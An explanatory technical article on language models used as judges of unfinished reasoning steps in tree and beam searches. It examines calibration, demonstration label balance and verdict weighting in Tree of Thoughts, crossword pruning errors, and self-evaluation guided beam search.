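# Language models as judges of intermediate reasoning steps: how examples shift their scores and when low scores discard correct paths

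## How a language model scores an unfinished chain of reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers use these models to solve problems and also as judges, which read a text and return a score or a verdict on it. A judge can score a solution to a mathematics or logic problem while the solution is still incomplete, and a search program can act on that score. The search program has a model write several beginnings of a solution, continues the ones that score well, and prunes (never continues) the others. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of tree search among the four main ways to improve answers by using extra computation at the time of answering.

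The scores depend on the reasoning, but also on the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the scored examples often included in the judge's prompt. A score that is too low can end a line of reasoning that was leading to the right answer, while one that is too high lets a mistaken line continue.

### Chains, steps and partial chains

Take a small problem. Pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5 dollars. Maya buys 4 pens and some notebooks and pays 27 dollars in all. How many notebooks does she buy? A model might write:

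1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. That leaves 27 − 12 = 15 dollars for notebooks.
3. 15 ÷ 5 = 3, so Maya buys 3 notebooks.

The three lines form a reasoning chain, and each line is a step. A partial chain is the problem plus the steps written so far, before any final answer. Here, that is the problem plus line 1, or the problem plus lines 1 and 2. Where a step ends is a matter of convention. Programs often split chains at sentence ends or blank lines, so the size of a step varies with the model's writing habits, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. A judge that scores steps is called a step judge.

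### Is the step correct, or can the chain still get there?

A developer can put either of these questions to a judge, and the answers can differ.

A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps and contains no error. This definition is hard to apply after a mistake. Suppose line 1 had read 4 × 3 = 11 and line 2 had read 27 − 11 = 16. The subtraction in line 2 is right, but it uses a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling the whole chain so far, so a chain with an error counts as wrong from that step on.

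Prospects look forwards. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial chain as

p = Pr(the model eventually gives a correct answer | the problem and the steps so far).

A program can estimate p, the probability that a partial chain leads to a correct answer, by having a model finish the chain N times and counting the K correct finishes, so that p ≈ K/N. The estimate depends on which model finishes the chain. If a strong model succeeds in 14 of 16 attempts and a weak one in 6 of 16, the estimates for the same partial chain are about 0.88 and 0.38. A judge that has learned the strong model's figure perfectly will still overrate the weak model's chances by 0.5. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, observed this bias on mathematics problems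 with images. When a small model wrote the continuations, their trained judge gave scores that were too high, especially on problems unlike its training data.

A step can be correct without helping to reach the answer. After line 1, the model might write, "A notebook costs 2 dollars more than a pen." That is true, but no later line needs it. The step does little harm here, since the chain can continue with line 2. In other problems, a correct step can put the answer out of reach. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution that Lee and Hockenmaier give is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A player who starts with 5 × 7 = 35 has made no arithmetic error, but no combination of 35, 4 and 6 gives 24. A judge scoring correctness should accept that step, while a judge scoring whether the chain can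 still reach the answer should give it the lowest possible score.

A flawed chain can also reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the share of such cases was as high as 51.8% on the olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH collection.

Judge prompts differ on whether to penalize steps that are true but unhelpful. *NeuReasoner* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to check only whether a statement is false and to ignore inefficient or circular steps. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) includes a rubric that gives the top score of 5 only to chains in which every step is necessary, and deducts points for steps that do not advance the solution. The remark about the price difference would pass under the *NeuReasoner* prompt but lose points under the rubric.

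In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) inserted true but useless steps into solutions of school arithmetic problems and counted how many each trained judge accepted. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 97% of the irrelevant steps. ReasonEval-34B, whose training also covers redundancy, accepted 3% of them, but it still accepted 78% of steps that repeated an earlier line. A judge of correctness is supposed to accept true statements, so the 97% is a problem only when a search program treats the score as a forecast.

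### What the judge returns

The simplest output is a verdict word such as "correct" or "incorrect", though some search systems use a few graded words. A number on a scale gives more detail. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for measuring uncertainty, has templates for both verdict words and numeric scores. The templates allow two values (0 and 1), three values (with 0.5 for "uncertain"), five evenly spaced values, or any number between 0 and 1.

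A finer score is available inside the model. Before it prints a verdict, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, turn these into a score by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that amount to YES and dividing by the total for YES and NO:

p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / [P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens)].

If YES has probability 0.54, NO has 0.18 and unrelated tokens share the rest, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18) = 0.75. The printed verdict would be YES whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99, so a program that receives only the verdict cannot rank the chains that passed.

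The same idea works for a numerical scale. If the allowed scores are s₁ to s_K and the judge gives them probabilities p₁ to p_K, rescaled to add up to 1, the expected score is each score times its probability, summed:

E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_K p_K.

Suppose a judge scores partial chains from 1 to 5. For one chain, it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. For another, it assigns 0.15 to 2, 0.30 to 3, 0.45 to 4 and 0.10 to 5. Both chains get a 4 if the judge reports the most likely score, but their expected scores are 4.2 and 3.5.

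In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score on pairs of responses that people had already ranked. The expected score identified the preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the gap. On a nine-point scale, the most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and in 17% with GPT-4o. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that expected scores worked better in most of their runs. Each of the five scoring ranges they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best for at least one pairing of judge and dataset, so they found no single best scale. Most of this evidence concerns finished texts, so the percentages may not apply to partial chains, but ties cause the same problem for a search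 that must choose among near-equal beginnings.

Developers often ask a judge to reason in writing before it gives a score, but this makes the expected score less useful because it narrows the distribution it averages over. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored one response at a time, the average standard deviation, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. The written reasoning largely determines the number that follows, so little of the earlier uncertainty remains to average over.

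If a provider doesn't expose token probabilities, a program can ask the judge the same question several times and average the answers. With enough repeats, the average approaches the expected score under the sampling settings in use. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which concerns verdicts on pairs of responses, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. That many repeats is rarely practical in a search that scores hundreds of partial chains.

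In the remaining format, voting, the judge sees two or more candidates together and names the best, and the program counts the votes over several rounds or several judges. As with YES and NO, the program can read the choice from token probabilities; *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares the probability of "A" with that of "B". A vote ranks the candidates but doesn't measure how good each one is, so it can't show that all of them are bad. Voting also introduces a bias toward one position in the list, so *The Format is the Filter* (2026) recommends swapping the order of the candidates. The same paper favours a 5-point or 100-point scale over a two-way verdict, but its test could not tell whether two-way verdicts did worse because of the format itself or because they require ties to be broken at random.

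### Instructions and demonstrations

A judge's prompt contains instructions and the item to score. It may also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that each show an item and its score or verdict. For the notebook problem, a demonstration could consist of another shopping problem, two lines of its solution and the words "Score: 2". A prompt without demonstrations is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. Demonstrations affect the score only as part of the input text and don't change the model's parameters.

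Developers add scored demonstrations to the prompt to fix the output format and to show how strict the judge should be. The label balance of these demonstrations, meaning the proportions in which the possible scores appear, can also affect the model's scores. If five of six demonstrations carry a low score, the model may favor a low score for the next item, whatever its merits. This effect adds to the model's label prior, its tendency to output a given score independent of the item, which researchers can measure and partly correct. A score shift is a general rise or fall in scores that does not come from the quality of the items.

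### Right order, wrong level

Whether a score shift does damage depends on how a program uses the scores. Two properties of a judge need separate names here. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of the steps that a calibrated judge scores 0.8, about 80% are correct. Discrimination is the ability to score correct steps above incorrect ones, whatever the absolute level. For judges of prospects, the share of continuations that reach the answer takes the place of the share of correct steps. Here are six invented partial chains:

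| Partial chain | Share of continuations that reach the answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The judge ranks all six chains correctly, so its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is poor because each score is half the true probability. A program that keeps the three highest-scoring chains keeps A, B and C, as it would with the true probabilities. If it instead keeps only chains scoring at least 0.5, it discards all six, even though four were more likely than not to reach the correct answer.

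Park and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores changes their calibration but not the ranking. Gulati and Wunder make it for programs that select a fixed number of items. The level of the scores matters when a program compares them with a cutoff or uses them to decide how much work to do. For deciding how much work to do, Park and colleagues give a formula: a program needs about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) continuations, rounded up, to have probability C of at least one correct finish, where p is the probability that a single continuation finishes correctly. For chain E and C = 0.95, a program needs 6 continuations at the true value of 0.40 but would run 14 if it used the judge's score of 0.20. The trained judges that Park and colleagues measured instead gave scores that were too high, which leads a program to stop too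 soon.

Researchers commonly measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. For calibration, they can use the expected calibration error, which sorts items into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and actual frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. In the table, with each chain in its own bin, the gap averages 0.30. A judge that gave all six chains 0.60 would have an error of zero, because 0.60 is the true average, but its scores would be useless for choosing among them.

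### Rejecting good steps and accepting bad ones

When a program turns scores into decisions, a judge can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection is a correct step or chain that the judge calls wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong step or chain that the judge calls correct. Suppose a judge rules on 100 steps, of which 70 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 56 | 14 (false rejections) | 70 |
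| Wrong steps | 12 (false acceptances) | 18 | 30 |

The false rejection rate is 20% (14 out of 70), and the false acceptance rate is 40% (12 out of 30). Overall accuracy is 74%, only four points above the 70% that a judge would score by accepting everything.

A judge is too strict if it often rejects correct steps and too lenient if it often accepts wrong ones, and the same judge can be both. Raising the cutoff reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a judge that is better at telling correct steps from wrong ones can reduce both. After a false acceptance, later checks may still catch the error, but a pruned chain is not reconsidered unless the program can backtrack.

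### Prompted judges and process reward models

Everything so far applies to a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to act as a judge. The main alternative is a process reward model (PRM), which developers train to score the steps of a solution. In the usual design, a small extra layer on top of a language model outputs a single number. An outcome reward model scores only the finished response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the difference as one reward at the last token versus one at the end of each step. Some newer PRMs resemble prompted judges in that they write out a rationale before they judge a step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these PRMs generative.

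*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "PRM" (process reward model) both for models that predict whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether the solution will eventually succeed. What a model's score measures depends on its training labels. Human annotators mark steps as right or wrong. A cheaper method runs continuations from a step and checks how many reach the known answer, so its labels reflect how likely the step is to lead to that answer.

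Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the effect of this choice by labelling the same 860,000 solutions once by continuations and once with a prompted judge, then training a PRM on each set. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, the PRM trained on continuations scored 40.1 and the one trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5. A third PRM, trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples, scored 56.5. The order reversed when the task was to pick the best of eight finished solutions. Average accuracy was 65.9% with continuation labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels. These gaps are small, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three PRMs, at 66.2%. The ProcessBench gaps are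 large enough to take seriously, and because the first two PRMs were trained on the same solutions, the difference between them is hard to attribute to anything except the labels.

During training, a PRM learns how strictly to score steps, and changing this requires retraining it or adjusting its scores afterwards. A prompted judge's strictness depends on its prompt. A developer can change the question, the scale or the demonstrations in a minute, and can unintentionally shift every score in the search by doing so.

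## Tree of Thoughts: verdicts of "sure", "likely" and "impossible"

Tree of Thoughts is a tree search of the kind described above, with a prompted model as the judge. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Tree of Thoughts* and ran their experiments in May 2023 with GPT-4, then the leading model. GPT-4 also acts as the judge, with a different prompt. In two of the three tasks it answers with a verdict word, and in the third, creative writing, it votes among plans. They wrote that a verdict only had to be "approximately helpful for decision making".

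They also published their prompts and code, so anyone can check which demonstrations the judge's prompt included and how the program used each verdict.

### One round of the Game of 24

The first task is the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle introduced earlier. Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by how long people need, and tested on numbers 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. A solution takes three equations, each replacing two numbers with one. The program works in rounds:

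1. The proposer, GPT-4 with a single demonstration, lists possible next equations and the numbers left after each.
2. The judge reads the numbers left, tries a few lines of arithmetic and ends with "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program asks it three times about each candidate.
3. The program converts each verdict to a number (20 for "sure", 1 for "likely", 0.001 for "impossible"), adds up the three and keeps the five candidates with the highest totals.

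Three rounds produce the equations. In a fourth, the model writes out the whole expression, and a separate judge prompt checks it.

The table shows seven possible first steps for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The third column is arithmetic, but the verdicts are invented to show how the totals work.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three verdicts | Total | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
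| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) | sure, sure, likely | 41 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: 4 × (9 − 3) | sure, likely, likely | 22 | Yes |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No | sure, impossible, impossible | 20.002 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No | likely, likely, likely | 3 | Yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: (19 − 13) × 4 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | No |
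| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | No |

Two of the five places go to dead ends. The step 9 + 10 = 19 leads to 24 but falls one verdict short of being kept. This does no harm here because three other good candidates remain. In a puzzle with only one workable first step, the same verdicts would have ruled out the solution.

The judge is given only the numbers left, not the original puzzle or the earlier equations. It can therefore assess whether the chain can still reach 24, but it cannot catch an earlier mistake. If the proposer wrote 13 − 9 = 4 and then listed only one of the two 4s, the judge would assess the wrong numbers with no sign of the error. In a real example from a version of the program on Wolfram Cloud, one of the five final chains for the input 4, 5, 6, 10 had only a 12 left but continued with "2 * 12 = 24". It then listed 8, 8 and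 24 as the numbers left. The 8s appear in the proposer's demonstration but not in the puzzle.

The original program also stores each total and reuses it when the same numbers come up again in the same order. This saves calls to the model, but a wrong total then applies to every route that leads to those numbers.

### Eight demonstrations and three numbers

Yao (2023) released the prompts and code in the repository *tree of thought llm*. The judge's prompt for unfinished chains contains eight demonstrations, each with some numbers, brief working and a verdict.

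| Verdict | Numbers in the demonstrations | Count | Converted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 10 14; 4 4 10; 4 9 11 | 3 | 20 |
| likely | 5 7 8; 5 6 6 | 2 | 1 |
| impossible | 11 12; 10 10 11; 1 3 3 | 3 | 0.001 |

Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a programming walk-through, reproduces the same eight demonstrations and three numbers. The Wolfram Cloud version instead converts "impossible" to 0.1, and Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, gives the values as 2, 1 and 0.

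The middle verdict is "maybe" in the paper's account of the Game of 24, but "likely" in the prompt and the code. Anyone rebuilding the judge from the paper alone could use the wrong word. Because the code counts only exact matches, an answer of "maybe" would add 0 to the total, slightly less than "impossible" does.

One of the demonstrations has a questionable verdict. The working for 5, 6, 6 shows two combinations that don't make 24 and ends with "likely", but 5 × 6 − 6 is 24. The other "likely" example, 5, 7, 8, cannot make 24. So four of the eight sets of numbers can reach 24 and four cannot, which the verdicts only partly show. The repository's sample run also includes 5, 6, 6. For the input 4, 5, 6, 10, the printed solution starts with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves those three numbers, and then reaches 24.

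The prompt also contains the answer to part of the worked example above. After 13 − 9 = 4, the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10, which the third demonstration labels "sure" and combines in an equation that reaches 24. A judge could simply copy the correct verdict, so 4, 9, 10, 13 illustrates the method well but is a poor test of the judge.

The conversion makes "sure" far heavier than the other two verdicts. One "sure" is worth 20 "likely" verdicts or 20,000 "impossible" ones. With three samples, the most a candidate can collect without a "sure" is 3, so the program in effect ranks candidates by how many times the judge wrote "sure" and uses the number of "likely" verdicts only to separate candidates that are level. Sharon's values would give a different order:

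| Three verdicts | Total with 20, 1, 0.001 | Total with 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| three sure | 60 | 6 |
| two sure, one impossible | 40.001 | 4 |
| one sure, two likely | 22 | 4 |
| one sure, two impossible | 20.002 | 2 |
| three likely | 3 | 3 |
| two likely, one impossible | 2.001 | 2 |
| three impossible | 0.003 | 0 |

In the published code, one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts score far higher in total than three "likely" verdicts. They would score lower if "sure" counted as 2, "likely" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.

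The lopsided scale is sensible because a "sure" in this game normally comes with an equation that reaches 24, which proves the candidate can work if the arithmetic is right. Failing to find an equation in a few lines is only weak evidence that none exists. According to the Wolfram Cloud notebook, the heavy weight is meant to avoid missing paths that can reach a solution. If the judge finds the equation for a good candidate in only 40% of its attempts, the chance of at least one "sure" in three samples is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

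If the judge wrongly writes "sure" for a dead end 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in three samples is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A single wrong "sure" ranks the dead end above every candidate that earned only "likely". Yao marked the three numbers assigned to the verdicts "ad hoc" in the code, and Yao and colleagues do not report trying others. Anything in the prompt that makes the judge write "sure" more or less often has a large effect on the totals, but it changes which chains survive only if it affects some candidates more than others.

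Ties are another weak point. Three verdicts can produce only ten different totals, so many candidates get the same one. In a scored round in the Wolfram Cloud notebook, one of nine candidates got 41 and the other eight got either 3 or 2.1. When totals are equal, the original code keeps the candidate that the proposer listed first. Some of the places below the clear favorites therefore depend on the proposer's listing order.

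### How much of the success belongs to the judge?

Yao and colleagues solved 4% of the games with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where GPT-4 writes one solution from start to finish. The search solved 45% when it kept one candidate per round and 74% when it kept five. Yao later reran the five-candidate version and it solved 69%, a difference Yao attributed to randomness in GPT's output. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) reports lower figures for the same method, 37% with one candidate and 56% with five. The 18-point gap between 74% and 56% is rather large for chance on 100 games, so some part of the set-up probably differed.

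None of these figures isolates the judge's effect. The rise from 4% to 45% came with three additions together: a list of alternatives at every step, much more computation, and the judge. Computation alone does not explain that rise. Yao and colleagues also sampled 100 chain-of-thought attempts per game and counted the game as solved if any attempt was right. This solved 49% of games, using about 6,700 generated tokens per game against 5,500 for the search. The rise from 45% to 74% came with the same judge, but keeping more candidates makes its mistakes less damaging, since a good candidate now survives even if it is ranked fifth.

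An appendix to the paper comes closer to separating the parts. Yao and colleagues swapped in the weaker GPT-3.5 as proposer, as judge, or as both:

| | GPT-4 judges | GPT-3.5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 proposes | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 31% | 19% |

Changing the judge moved the success rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, and changing the proposer moved it by 43 to 45. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing steps was the bottleneck. With only 100 games, a 10-point difference could be partly luck, although its direction is the same in both rows. The comparison of proposers is also slightly imperfect, because GPT-3.5 needed three demonstrations in the proposer's prompt, while GPT-4 had one.

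In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the two roles more carefully. To test judges, they replaced the proposer with a program that supplied workable steps at a fixed rate, set between 20% and 80%, and used models of about 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters as judges. Success rates on the Game of 24 were almost the same with all three judges. To test proposers, they replaced the judge with a program that chose correctly at a fixed rate, and the larger models did much better.

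In the second experiment, success rose steadily as the artificial judge became more accurate, so a better judge would have helped, but the three real judges did not differ much. Chen and colleagues also found that fewer than a quarter of the distinct steps their models proposed in the first two rounds of the Game of 24 could still lead to 24, compared with half of the number sets in Yao's demonstrations. Good candidates were therefore about twice as common in the demonstrations as among those models' proposals, though nobody has measured whether this led the judge to give more favorable verdicts.

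In another setting, the choice of judge made a clear difference. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) used WebShop, a simulated online store where a program must find and buy an item that matches a description. They kept GPT-3.5 as the proposer and always followed the judge's top choice. Over 500 tasks, the success rate was 26.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge and 40.6% with GPT-4o. After they trained the Llama judge to look one step ahead, the success rate with it was 36.6%. The judge may have mattered more in this setting partly because a search that follows only the top choice has no other candidates to fall back on.

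Two follow-ups to Tree of Thoughts kept the prompted judge but used its answers differently. *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts* also accounts for the judge's uncertainty about a chain. It reports 42% with one candidate and 65% with five, which are 5 and 9 points higher than its own figures for the original method.

*Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) treats the three verdicts as noisy observations of a partial chain's true worth, which the program cannot see directly. The program can then continue the current chain, roll back to the previous step, or generate a different next step. A planning algorithm called POMCP chooses among these by simulating what might follow, spending more effort on branches that have gone well so far. An unfavorable verdict lowers a branch's priority, but the search can still return to it given enough time.

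Plan of Thoughts solved 89.4% of the games, compared with 74% for the original Tree of Thoughts. This large gain is weak evidence about the judge because so much else changed. Liu used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the proposer. The search could run for up to an hour per game, though it solved 83.7% of the games within ten minutes. The judge also answered with a single token, without the lines of arithmetic that Yao's demonstrations encourage.

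### Crosswords: one "impossible" closes a branch

In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues counted an "impossible" verdict as a very small number, so a chain that received one could still be kept. In their crossword task, a single "impossible" was enough to discard a path.

The puzzles are five-by-five grids with ten clues. The program fills in one word at a time until the position looks hopeless, then backtracks to the previous position and tries another word. It stops after 100 steps. The proposer rates its suggestions from "certain" to "low", and those ratings determine which word the program tries first. The judge decides whether a position is hopeless. For each clue, it receives the letters already fixed and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" to whether a five-letter word with that meaning could fit. If it answers "impossible" for any clue, the program prunes the whole branch, so in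 practice "sure" and "maybe" have the same effect.

A single mistake is much more likely to discard a correct path under this rule than when three verdicts are added up. The published code asks about each clue only once, so no second sample can offset a mistake, and each extra clue is another chance to make one. If the judge wrongly rejects a fillable clue 5% of the time and checks eight such clues, with independent errors, the chance that it closes a good position is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

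Yao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes made such errors, calling a word impossible even when the whole grid was filled in correctly. Their example is "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". This can happen because the code sends the judge filled-in words as well as unfinished ones, skipping only clues with four or more blanks. Yao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did not know some of the rare and obsolete words that small crosswords rely on, and that looking words up outside the model could help.

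To see what pruning was worth, they switched it off and ran the same 20 puzzles again:

| | With pruning | Without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letters | 78% | 65.4% |
| Correct words | 60% | 41.5% |
| Puzzles solved in the final output | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Puzzles where the search reached the solution at some point | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The search did better with pruning on every row, and the share of correct words rose from 41.5% to 60%. The judge sometimes closed good branches, as in the "agend" example, but pruning still helped overall because the search had only 100 steps. Without pruning, it spent many of them filling in grids that were already wrong.

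The harm from pruning shows in which puzzles each version solved. Of the four solutions that the unpruned search reached, three were to puzzles that the pruning version could not solve within its 100 steps. If "solve" means reaching the solution at any point, the two versions together solved 10 of the 20 puzzles, compared with 7 for the pruning version alone. With a judge that made fewer false rejections, the pruning version might have solved some of those three and kept the benefit of pruning. However, this argument is based on only three of the 20 puzzles.

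In the last two rows, both versions found three solutions that they did not return. The program returns the deepest grid it explored, or the first of them if several are equally deep, and that grid is not always the correct one. These losses come from the rule for choosing the final output rather than from the judge, and they explain why the unpruned search found four solutions but returned only one.

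The crossword prompt has six demonstrations, two for each verdict, so the labels are balanced, but their content may have made the judge too strict. In both "impossible" examples, the working tries a word or two, finds none that fit and rejects the clue because the letter pattern looks unlikely. Both "maybe" examples also fail to find a word, but in those only two letters are fixed or the pattern looks common. One of them is "Dewy; roscid" with the letters r _ _ _ l. The answer is "roral", which appears in one of the solved crosswords that Yao and colleagues used as examples elsewhere in their prompts. The demonstrations thus steer the judge toward "maybe" when it can't find a word and most letters are open, and toward "impossible" when an odd pattern is nearly complete. A judge that followed them would wrongly reject a rare word that is almost or completely filled in.

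The prompt could plausibly add to the vocabulary problem in this way, but Yao and colleagues did not test it. They did not vary the number, order or working of the "impossible" examples in either task, and they suggested vocabulary as the cause of the false rejections. Later studies have changed the models, the search algorithm and the way the program combines verdicts, but no published rerun appears to have changed only the mix of verdicts in the demonstrations and counted how many good branches the search then loses.

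## Self-evaluation guided beam search: the probability of "correct" as a score

*Decomposition Enhances Reasoning via Self-Evaluation Guided Decoding* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a search system whose judge answers a multiple-choice question about each step. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "correct", whereas Yao and colleagues assigned their own numbers to three verdict words. The system uses Codex, a discontinued OpenAI model for writing computer code. The method is called "self-evaluation" because Codex both writes the steps and judges them, with a different prompt for each job.

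### The score is the probability of one letter

For arithmetic problems, Codex writes a short Python program, and each line counts as a step. A Python interpreter runs the finished program to get the answer. This format is called PAL (program-aided language models). For commonsense questions, the steps are ordinary sentences.

After each step, the judge's prompt asks whether the step is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is

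C(sₜ) = P(A | demonstrations, problem, steps s₁ to sₜ).

This score is the plain probability of the letter A, whereas Gulati and Wunder's formula divides that probability by the total for both letters. The difference should usually be small, since the answer in every demonstration is one of the two letters, which leaves little probability for anything else.

In the demonstrations that Xie and colleagues printed, A always stands for "correct". A model that tends to answer A regardless of the question would therefore score both good and bad steps too high. The letter also comes before any explanation, so the model scores each step without first writing out its reasoning about it.

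### Beam search and the combined score

A beam search keeps a fixed number of partial chains, k. In each round, the model writes n possible next steps for every chain, and the program scores all n × k results and keeps k of them. The Game of 24 search in Tree of Thoughts works this way with k = 5. The method is still in use, and *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes two beam searches as baselines, one that adds up scores for the steps so far and one that uses a forecast of the final outcome.

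Beam search with a trained judge came before self-evaluation guided beam search. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, which they called a value function, to complete the phrase "The above reasoning steps are" with "correct" or "incorrect". They scored partial chains by the log probability of "correct". For every correct training example, they made an incorrect one by swapping in a randomly chosen fact. A step counted as correct only if it was valid and lay on the shortest route to the answer, so the score reflected usefulness as well as validity. On logic puzzles that need five steps, the search raised accuracy from 38.4% to 63.4%. With a value function trained on school science questions instead, accuracy on the same puzzles was 61.7%.

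Xie and colleagues replaced the training with demonstrations in a prompt. They also combined the judge's score with a second quantity, P, the probability that the model assigned to the step when writing it. For a chain of T steps, the combined score is

E = ∏ P(sₜ)^λ × C(sₜ)^(1−λ), multiplied over t = 1 to T.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, so each step contributes the square root of P × C.

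To choose the survivors, the program can simply take the k highest values of E. It can also draw k chains at random, without repeats, with probabilities proportional to

exp(E / τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the draw is. At τ = 0, the search always keeps the top k, and Xie and colleagues used this setting when they wanted a single answer. When they wanted varied chains for a majority vote, they started τ at 0.5 for programs and 0.2 for written reasoning, and halved it after every step.

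The calculation below uses invented probabilities for two versions of a reasoning chain for the notebook problem from the first section. Both versions start with the cost of the pens, 4 × 3 = 12. Version X then subtracts that cost from the 27 dollars, while version Y mistakenly subtracts the number of pens.

| Step | P | C | √(P × C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, in both versions: 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
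| Step 2 in X: 27 − 12 = 15 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Step 2 in Y: 27 − 4 = 23 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The totals are 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.4032 for X and 0.72 × 0.36 = 0.2592 for Y. Y would rank first on P alone, 0.52 to 0.31, so the judge's scores reverse the order. If only one chain can survive and τ is 0, the program keeps X. If the starting temperature is 0.5, τ has fallen to 0.25 by the second round. exp(0.4032 / 0.25) is about 5.02 and exp(0.2592 / 0.25) is about 2.82, so the program keeps X with probability 5.02 / 7.84, or 64%.

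Because the score is a product, a low C lowers it in every later round. Version Y keeps its factor of 0.36 however good its next steps are. If a score shift multiplied every C by the same factor, chains of equal length would keep their order, though their chances in a random draw would become more equal.

### What the demonstrations taught

Xie and colleagues wrote the judge's demonstrations by hand, starting from Codex's attempts at training problems. Each one shows a problem, a chain and a verdict after every step, often with a reason. Their appendix prints one demonstration for each of ten prompts, and the verdicts can be counted:

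| Prompts | "Correct" | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Six for programs (arithmetic, dates, counting objects) | 32 | 7 |
| One for arithmetic in sentences | 3 | 2 |
| Three for commonsense questions | 5 | 5 |
| All ten | 40 | 14 |

In the printed program demonstrations, 82% of verdicts are "correct", compared with half in those for commonsense questions. The printed demonstrations are only a sample, because nine of the ten prompts contained between two and five demonstrations. The prompt for counting objects had only one, with ten "correct" verdicts and one "incorrect".

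All ten printed chains contain a mistake. The usual rule is to reject the step that makes the mistake and accept later steps that only pass it on. One program should compute the area left after a dog tears a quarter off a square sheet of paper, but its second-to-last line stores the whole area as the result. That line gets a B, and the last line, which returns the result, gets an A with a note that the value is wrong. This rule fits the product well because the bad line has already lowered it.

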